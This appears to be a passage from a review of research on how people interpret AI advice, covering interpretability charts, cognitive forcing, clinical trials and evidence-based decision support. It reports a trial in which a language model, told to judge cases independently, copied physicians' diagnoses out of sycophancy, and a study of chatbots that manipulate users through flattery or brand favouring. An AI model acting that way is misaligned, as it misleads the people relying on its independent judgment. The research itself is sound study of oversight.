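Data/Frame theory describes how people might investigate a model. A frame is a structure, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis, that accounts for the data people have and guides their search for more. Klein, Moon and Hoffman argued in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006) that people always begin with some frame, however minimal. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* page describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data.

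In the earlier example of the doctor with the shadow on the lung, "cancer" is a frame, and it leads the doctor to look at the smoking history and check whether the shadow has grown. If a scan from five years ago shows the same shadow at the same size, the doctor can explain this away (perhaps the tumour grows slowly) and keep the frame, or replace it with "old scar" and start looking for a past infection. The doctor chooses which data to look for based on the frame, and may change it after seeing them.

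An interpretability tool could interfere with this in two ways. First, if the classifier's answer appears first, it may become the doctor's starting frame. Second, the explanation covers only the data the classifier used, so if the classifier never received the old scan, no feature attribution will point to it. These problems are one argument for hypothesis-driven support, in which the person chooses the options and the AI supplies evidence for and against them. According to Matuschak's notes on *Making Sense of Sensemaking 1*, Klein and his co-authors already doubted in 2006 that the automated aids people were proposing would help with sensemaking as people experience it.

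### Data scientists reading SHAP and additive-model charts

People who build models should be the best at reading interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used charts from an additive model and five used SHAP charts.

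The researchers had asked other data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, and built six of those problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as can happen when missing values are handled carelessly. The model then learned a strong association between being 38 and having a high income, and its predictions spiked at that age.

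Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would still work, a problem they hardly needed a chart to notice. Four of the problems were errors in the data themselves, and participants caught these in only 11 of 44 chances. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but the participant took the spike as a fact about incomes when it came from bad data. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

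In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two chart types. About half did not understand the axes at all and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who saw SHAP's.

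Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the respondents nonsensical charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable, and the model as no less ready for use, than the other respondents did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the model was ready. More experienced respondents were less willing to deploy it.

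Reputation also seems to have influenced the data scientists, as the social property would suggest. One of the 11 participants in the first study reasoned that because SHAP was publicly available, it "must be doing something right." But neither study had a group without tools, so the data scientists might have missed just as many problems on their own.

### An experiment with five groups

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with people who had no interpretability tool. They recruited 119 people with machine-learning experience, gave them a similar model of the same census data, and asked five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove or which change would flip a prediction. One group had only an ordinary coding notebook with some hints. Two groups had ready-made charts, one from an additive model and the other from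 SHAP. The other two had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, where they could edit a case and watch the prediction change.

| | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Additive-model charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
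| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the questions as people with no tool. Their accuracy was roughly 17 percentage points lower, which the paper reports as 17%, and they got more than a quarter fewer questions right.

People found the interactive dashboards more tiring than the charts, finished just as quickly and did no better, although the researchers had expected interactivity to make them explore and think harder. One participant complained that the What-If Tool had so many colours, words and toggles that getting anything out of it felt like a burden.

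### Satisficing and simpler accounts

Kaur and colleagues explain these results through bounded rationality, the idea that people decide sensibly within limits on their time, attention and information. They often satisfice, which means they choose an option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them.

The paper illustrates this with passenger records from the Titanic. A model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger, who paid $52.55 and belonged to a family of three, survived the sinking. Changing either the family size to five or the fare to $10 would make the model predict death. Changing the age to 70 would not flip the prediction for someone in first class, though it seems plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive. A person who looks for a change that would flip the prediction and stops at the first plausible one might choose the fare and be right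 or choose the age and be wrong, without being able to tell which.

The census questions were similar, each with five possible answers, two right and three wrong. One wrong answer matched what a hasty look at the chart would suggest, another matched a common belief about income, and the third had little to support it. For example, one question showed the chart for a person who had never married, hid the model's prediction, and asked what it was. The features pushing the prediction up outweighed those pushing it down, so the right answer was an income above $50,000. Somebody in a hurry might choose the lower income because they noticed one large negative bar, or because they assumed single people earn less.

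The scores could also reflect guessing. Two of the five answers were right, so a person who guessed every time would average 40%, and the groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Kaur and colleagues treat the large number of plausible answers as a sign of satisficing. But they classed three of the five options as plausible (one right and two wrong), so guessing would produce plausible answers 60% of the time, which is how often people with tools chose them. Guessing probably doesn't explain everything, because the plausible mistakes fell mainly on the answer that looked obvious from the chart. Still, participants received a $25 gift card however well they did, and some may have hurried.

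Misreading could also explain many of the errors. If hardly anyone knows what a SHAP score is, as the 2020 survey suggests, people can study the chart carefully and still get the question wrong. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools chose the visually obvious wrong answer less often, but experience explained only a small part of the difference. Misreading also doesn't explain why people stopped after four minutes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pay for accuracy or keep people on the task for twenty minutes. People who were settling for a quick answer should then improve, while those who misunderstand the charts might only become more confident in their wrong answers.

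The group without tools may have done better because its members wrote more of their own code and read more of the documentation. People who make a chart themselves have a better idea of what is in it. The group also spent part of its extra time coding, so the fivefold difference in time overstates how much longer its members spent thinking about the answers.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that people satisficed, taking shortcuts with the static charts because these were so easy and with the dashboards because these were so hard. That may be true, but they came up with the explanation for the dashboards after seeing the data, and a theory that predicts shortcuts from both low and high effort is hard to refute. They also found that people with less confidence in their answers were more accurate, and suggest that designs that make people less comfortable could help. But this correlation pools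 all five groups, and the group without tools was both less confident and more accurate, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between groups.

Satisficing is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment did not isolate it. There is stronger evidence that, on this task, practitioners who used finished charts and dashboards understood the model less well than those who used an ordinary notebook and some hints.

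### A fairness tool whose users felt they understood

Time on the task also mattered in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of people without technical training. The researchers built a dashboard called FairAware for checking whether an algorithm that recommends job vacancies treats groups of candidates fairly. Users can weight its four fairness measures to produce an overall score. The candidates were artificial, and the researchers had built in biases against women and older people, among others, so they knew what users should find.

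The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. They were asked to pick an attribute, such as age or gender, and name its most disadvantaged group. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Neither their scores on a test of how the measures worked nor their own sense of understanding predicted who would succeed. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, although they may also have been more careful to begin with. Successful participants also tended to be younger.

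People could find the worst-off group without understanding the measures because the dashboard made low scores easy to see. The median score on the test of understanding was only 43% after people used the tool, up from 40% before. How well people felt they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). Several users were overconfident, while a few others understood more than they thought.

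People were also unreliable judges of what had helped them. Seven said a graph of possible causes was the most helpful part, but only two of the seven had used it for its intended task. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short quiz questions to the tool, such as whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one measure got worse. These would at least detect the problem, and people who expect a question may read more carefully. The researchers have not yet tested this idea.

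### Organising the evidence and leaving the conclusion to the reader

Designers could also limit how much of the sensemaking the software does. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026), a paper about discussions among Wikipedia editors, uses Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's model of sensemaking, in which people search for material, extract the useful parts, organise them, build a case and tell a story. The paper limits AI support to the early stages.

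*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. A language model turns a judgment into a summary, a timeline, a graph of the court's reasoning and a table of evidence. For each piece of evidence, the table lists what it was meant to prove, whether the court accepted it and why, and how it affected the ruling. The items link to the relevant passages of the judgment. The tool does not assess whether the court was right or predict how an appeal would go.

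Sixteen people read one theft judgment as an ordinary PDF and another with JudgmentLens. With the tool, they finished in 10.4 minutes instead of 14.7 and found the work less demanding. Their ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.0 to 5.5 out of 7. Their scores on comprehension questions rose from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. As with FairAware, the evidence that the tool improved understanding is weaker than the evidence that it made people feel they understood.

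Chen and colleagues checked the AI's material by hand before the experiment and planted no errors in it, so they did not test overreliance. This matters because readers do less of the interpretation than it might seem. The language model selects the facts for the graph and infers which of them led to the ruling, so in Klein's terms it supplies the frame. A reader can follow a link to check that a sentence is in the judgment, but would have to read much more to discover that the graph had left out an important argument.

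Readers can also have trouble without such a structure. The same 16 people later read a third judgment with the help of the chatbot DeepSeek, and several struggled to use it because they did not know which points were important enough to ask about. One said that without having already read similar cases, "I would have been like a headless fly." Another, who went back to the PDF to verify the chatbot's answers, described the work as checking whether the AI was right, "not actively analyzing the case."

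## Asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's

An obvious remedy is to have people analyse the case themselves before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis slow people down when habit might mislead them.

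Designers have tried at least five versions. The table applies them to the doctor with the lung scan.

| Design | What the doctor does | What it is meant to interrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide first, then update | Records a diagnosis, sees the classifier's answer and explanation, and may change the diagnosis | Anchoring on the classifier's answer |
| Advice on request | Sees only the scan until pressing a button for the classifier's answer | Taking in advice automatically, or resisting it because nobody asked for it |
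| Forced wait | Looks at the scan for 30 seconds while the software appears to be working | Accepting an answer before forming any guess |
| Explanation without the answer | Reads the relevant facts about the shadow and draws the conclusion | Copying the answer without reading the reasons |
| Partial solution | Gets some of the reasoning and completes the rest | Accepting a finished answer without working through it |

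These designs differ in how much thinking they guarantee. A doctor can press the button immediately or let the 30 seconds pass without thinking about the case. A doctor who has to record a diagnosis first must at least come up with one, though it could be careless.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared the first three designs with ordinary explanations. They suspected that people rarely judge each AI suggestion on its merits and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI.

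In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would cut carbohydrates and how well it matched the flavour. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

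These are the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers on the meals the AI got wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those meals than people who had it, with or without forcing. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, which implies that people did worse on the meals the AI got right (their accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%). So some of the drop in overreliance was probably because people accepted less advice of any kind, good or bad. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so there is no evidence here that committing to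 an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for ordinary explanations. But their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system often were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who trust an AI more will tend to accept more of its mistakes.

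The researchers also measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right decisions (both the ingredient to remove and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

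### Explanations without answers

People may reject more of the AI's wrong answers because they are sticking with their own first guess, rather than because they read the explanations more carefully. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) distinguished the two by measuring learning, reasoning that people who think about an explanation should remember what was in it.

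Participants compared pairs of meals and said which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each underlying fact (for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat) came up in three questions. People answered the first alone, the second with help, and the third alone. The researchers measured learning as the gain in accuracy from the first question to the third, divided by the largest possible gain, so going from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. In each of three experiments, they compared one AI design with a baseline in which people heard only whether their answer was correct.

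| AI design | Learning with the AI | Learning in the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people answer the question they were given, but only the third produced more learning than the baseline, and a replication with new participants confirmed this. Someone who reads that avocados are fatty still has to work out which meal contains avocado and what follows from that.

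The researchers had expected deciding first to produce learning too, and were surprised that it didn't. They suggest that people who commit first may think harder about what they already know, but then accept or reject the AI's answer outright instead of combining it with that knowledge. That would fit the meal experiment, where forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right.

One reason for caution is that the AI in these experiments was always right. If an explanation contained a false fact, people might work their way to the wrong answer and then trust it more because they had reached it themselves. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the third design but to the recommended answer in the other two, which may have affected what people read. The final questions came within minutes, so the experiments measured only short-term learning. Finally, people high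 in need for cognition again benefited more (0.39 compared with 0.26).

Bihorac describes a 2026 trial with medical students in China that tested a similar idea over a longer period. One AI gave answers on request, while another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the tools were withdrawn, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questions alone diagnosed a difficult case correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test used a single case and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. Still, the results suggest that withholding the answer works better if the software gives people something to think about instead.

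Partial solutions have a weaker record. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. This may be because a complete solution includes the step where the AI went wrong, while a partial one may leave it out.

### Radiologists who judged first

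Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affects professionals' judgments. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the estimates and could revise. A red triangle flagged every finding with an AI confidence of at least 60%.

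Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who judged first reported 65%. Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off is a better test of the flag's own effect, because those findings should be much alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above, a jump of 28 points. For those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. The flags can't have caused much of this smaller jump, because these radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output. It probably reflects real differences between the findings. Subtracting it from the 28-point jump leaves about 13 points as the effect of seeing the flag early.

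Judging first protected the radiologists from anchoring, but it also kept them from making much use of the AI. They revised about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's. Reopening a finished judgment takes effort, and people dislike reversing themselves. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Both the differences and the groups were small.

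Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for those who saw the AI immediately, and 94% for the AI alone. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported no findings would have scored 93%. Both groups took a little over three minutes per X-ray, but the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful.

The anchoring occurred mostly with non-critical findings. Radiologists reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked carefully for life-threatening problems regardless of what the AI showed. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs another test. If another study finds the same pattern, designers could require a first judgment only for the routine findings that people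 tend to skim.

Columbia DBMI also describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its judgment first. Written explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

The order may affect the model as well as the doctor, because a language model can read the doctor's diagnosis before giving its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The model was supposed to produce its own analysis, compare the two sets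 of diagnoses and criticise both. The physicians could then discuss the case with it and revise their answers.

The physicians who went first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nearly 8 points in favor of AI first to less than 2 points in favor of physician first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on, and that difference was significant.

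This is evidence against a large benefit from having people make their own judgment first when the AI is strong. The model alone scored close to 90%, so anchoring on its answer was usually a good idea. The trial provides less evidence about what happens when the AI's advice is bad.

The physicians who went first were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists were. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model's criticisms, unlike a red triangle, may have given them a reason to reconsider.

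However, the physician's answers influenced the model's second opinion, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who saw the lists match might reasonably have felt more confident, even though the model had partly copied the physician's list.

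The instruction did not keep the model independent, so designers would do better to run it on the case alone and add the physician's answers afterwards. Bihorac suggests that hospitals, before buying a diagnostic tool, ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's.

### An AI that became less reliable

Giving a judgment before seeing the AI's ought to help most when the AI is failing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, 38% of them final-year medical students. The physicians classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening, and the other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The researchers told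 everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, its accuracy over four successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, and judging first did not help overall. On the last ten, physicians who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the AI's judgment first scored 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on all ten, so the groups over-relied on it 48% and 35% of the time, respectively. The gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 physicians and their scores varied widely. The last ten recordings also came with mismatched pictures of the sound, which were meant as an extra warning sign but may have confused the physicians in other ways.

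In the group that judged first, the accuracy of the physicians' first answers did not measurably decline as the AI got worse. But from the second set of ten onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes.

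The veterinary radiologists almost never gave up their first answers, but these physicians did so too readily, perhaps partly because they were told the AI was 96% accurate. A physician who kept disagreeing with it might sensibly conclude that the mistakes were their own. The physicians also got no feedback that could have corrected that conclusion.

### Psychiatric risk, manipulative chatbots and AI-written plans

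Forcing also failed in a study of 373 people that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

Their own experiment, with 150 people, concerned chatbots that steer users toward particular choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program warned users when it detected these tactics in the conversation. Without warnings, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they went along with 63.0%, which was not measurably different from the rate with no warning or with the simpler one. The extra effort therefore showed no sign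 of helping, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. A conversation also differs from a single diagnosis because repeated interruptions may compete with the task for people's attention.

What the forcing step asks people to think about may matter more than how much effort it takes. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI-written plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show before or while they carry out a request. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so they contained the errors too.

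Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready each was to use. One group then picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group identified the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only pressed a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the plan and draft again.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel harder, so the trade-off between effectiveness and effort that Buçinca and colleagues describe may not be inevitable. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, but asking about assumptions may have worked better because an assumption can be compared directly with the task description, while the consequences of changing a step are harder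 to check. Everyone in this experiment had already seen the AI's work, so the results also suggest that forcing can help even when the person doesn't go first.

### When going first should help

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps people only if they have their own information about the case, notice when it conflicts with that answer, and have some way to tell which of the two is wrong.

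The doctor from the earlier example shows why. The classifier scores 80 out of 100 alone, and the doctor disagrees with it on 33 patients. The doctor is right in 9 of these cases and the classifier in 24, so the result depends on which answers the doctor keeps:

final score = 80 + right answers kept − wrong answers kept

A doctor who goes first and never revises scores 80 + 9 − 24 = 65 and gets no benefit from the classifier. To outscore the classifier, a doctor who keeps 6 of the 9 right answers can keep at most 5 of the 24 wrong ones. Going first protects the 9 right answers, some of which might never have occurred to a doctor who saw the classifier's answer first, but it doesn't help the doctor tell them apart from the 24 wrong ones. It also doesn't help with the 11 patients whom the doctor and the classifier get wrong in the same way, and their agreement may make the doctor surer of those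 mistakes.

This accounts for much of the pattern in the experiments. In the meal experiment, people could see on the plate the ingredient the AI had missed, and forcing reduced overreliance when they chose the ingredient. The best replacement depended on a database of flavour molecules, which people knew little about. Without AI, they found the complete right answer only about 18% of the time, and forcing did not measurably reduce overreliance on the complete decision. The physicians listening to heart sounds had good information of their own and could see every disagreement, but nothing showed them that the AI was the one that was wrong. Violence is hard to predict, so people judging psychiatric risk may have had too little information of their own, though that is a guess.

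First answers can help reveal a problem even if the people who give them don't notice it. Suppose physicians are right about 75% of heart sounds unaided and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on about 30% of recordings if it is right 90% of the time, and on 75% if it is always wrong. Someone tracking the disagreement rate across a hospital would see such a rise and could check a sample of cases to find out whether the physicians or the AI had got worse.

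## Showing evidence for and against each option

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer usually still get a single answer to accept or reject. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that giving a single answer is itself the problem. He proposes hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI, in which the software shows evidence for and against the options the person chooses to examine but makes no recommendation. He contrasts this with recommendation-driven support, in which the AI gives an answer and then explains it.

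### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, confident or not, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The question favored Prudence, since few people would choose a friend who gives firm answers without being sure of them. The audience also only had to state a preference, which takes less effort than using a tool that works like Prudence.

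Miller argues that when something puzzles people, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the cause that fits best, at least until new evidence turns up. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this abductive reasoning, and Data/Frame theory describes much the same process in experts. For the doctor with the lung scan, the puzzle is the shadow, and the possible causes include cancer, an old scar and an infection. When a classifier answers "cancer", the doctor has a second puzzle, because the reason for that answer is also unknown. A feature attribution helps the doctor understand the classifier's answer, but the patient needs the doctor to work out what caused the shadow.

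Miller also objects that a recommendation takes control away from the person. A counterfactual explanation can show the doctor why the classifier did not choose "old scar", but not why "old scar" might be right, so a doctor who disagrees with the classifier gets little help. Miller argues that cognitive forcing does not fix this because it only delays the recommendation.

He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The result is good support for showing people the evidence against the option they favour, but weaker support for showing them every option at once.

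Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A recommendation may work better for decisions that are minor, rushed or made in bulk. He concedes that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that people will engage more with a tool that they control and that follows their natural way of reasoning, a claim that experiments can test.

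### Weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against an option, the software needs a measure of how strongly each feature counts. One such measure, the weight of evidence, comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a house may be low, medium or high priced. Bayes' rule gives the probability of "high" after seeing a feature:

P(high | feature) = P(feature | high) × P(high) ÷ P(feature)

The same rule holds for "not high". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(feature) and leaves the odds:

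odds of high after = odds of high before × [P(feature | high) ÷ P(feature | not high)]

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are in a good location, the ratio for a good location is 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the log of the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the feature makes no difference.

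If the three price ranges are equally common, the odds of "high" start at 1 to 2. The software then finds three features:

| Feature | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good location | 3 | +1.10 |
| Old building | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Fireplace | 2 | +0.69 |
| All three | 1.5 | +0.41 |

The odds rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The evidence favours "high" overall, but the house is still probably not high priced, because the starting probability was only a third. A display that shows only the weights leaves out this starting probability. That matters little when all options are equally common, but it could badly mislead a doctor who is comparing a rare disease with a common one.

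This method lets a person discount a feature and see how the result changes. For example, somebody who knows that the fireplace is bricked up can set its weight to zero, which leaves odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

Adding the weights is only correct if the features are independent, both among high-priced houses and among the rest. Suppose good construction and a good kitchen each have a likelihood ratio of 3, but the same houses always have both. The second feature then adds no information, and the probability of "high" should be 60%. Adding both weights counts the same evidence twice and gives 82%. The software can instead measure each feature's weight given the features it has already counted, but then the weight depends on the order in which it counts them.

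"Not high" causes a further problem because it mixes two classes. Suppose 10% of low-priced, 50% of medium-priced and 80% of high-priced houses have a good kitchen, the same percentages have a fireplace, and the two features are unrelated within each price range. If there are equal numbers of low- and medium-priced houses, 30% of the houses that are not high priced have a good kitchen and 30% have a fireplace. 13% of them have both, rather than the 9% expected if the features were independent in this group, because both features are more common in medium-priced houses than in low-priced ones.

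For a house with both features, adding the weights gives a probability of 78% for "high", 38% for "medium" and 1% for "low". These add up to 117%, and the correct figures are 71%, 28% and 1%. Comparing "high" directly with "medium" avoids mixing "medium" and "low" together, and Miller also suggests comparing an option with a specific rival. However, this gives the reader more comparisons to look at.

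### The house-price experiment

In 2024 a group that included Miller tested weight of evidence on 302 online participants. Each person saw 12 houses, described by six features such as age, location and construction quality, and estimated how likely each house was to be low, medium or high priced. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's predictions were wrong for half of them. Its confidence was high for half of the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones.

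One group saw the model's answer and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the answer, so they could not tell which price range the weights referred to. The third group saw no answer but could look up the weights for all three price ranges.

| | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation alone | Evidence for all options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
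| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The group with evidence for all options had a significantly better score than either other group, though the improvement was small.

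People who saw a recommendation agreed with the model's right answers only about 8 percentage points more often than with its wrong ones. The gap was about 22 points for people who saw evidence for all options. Many designs in earlier experiments reduced overreliance mostly by making people accept less advice of any kind, but the second group here seems to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

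For the two groups that saw no recommendation, "overreliance" means choosing the same wrong answer as the hidden model. Some of those people may have made the mistake on their own, and the study had no group without AI from which to estimate how many. Explanations alone also did worse here than in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, probably because it is easier to infer an answer from a fact about avocados than from an unlabelled bar chart.

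The model's 50% accuracy also favoured the new design. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing evidence for all options reduced overreliance by about 21 points and increased under-reliance by about 7. If those effects stayed the same, the design would lower people's accuracy once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold would probably be lower, because there were three price ranges and people who rejected a wrong one could still choose the other wrong one.

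Participants given evidence for all options did not feel significantly more in control than those given a recommendation, although control is central to Miller's argument. The two groups also did not differ in how much they trusted the tool or how demanding they found the task. Each person used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence for all options mentioned using it more often than the other groups did. Some also noticed when the model was uncertain. One wrote that "low" and "medium" had about the same amount of evidence for and against them, and chose "medium" because it seemed more balanced.

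The researchers call the main failure "deceptive evidence", meaning that the evidence is strongest for a wrong option. For one house, every feature supported "medium" and the evidence against "high" was strong. All the participants chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

When the model is wrong, the evidence it shows is likely to favor the wrong option, because its answer is the option that comes out ahead once the weights are added to the starting odds. If that option is only slightly ahead, people can see that the case is close and use their own knowledge, but if it is far ahead, showing evidence for every option may persuade them as much as a recommendation would.

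### Two experiments with less encouraging results

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement in people's decisions when they were shown evidence for and against each option. The 375 participants, all from Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The model gave the right answer for 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Participants saw evidence from the model's SHAP scores as bar charts and text.

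| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
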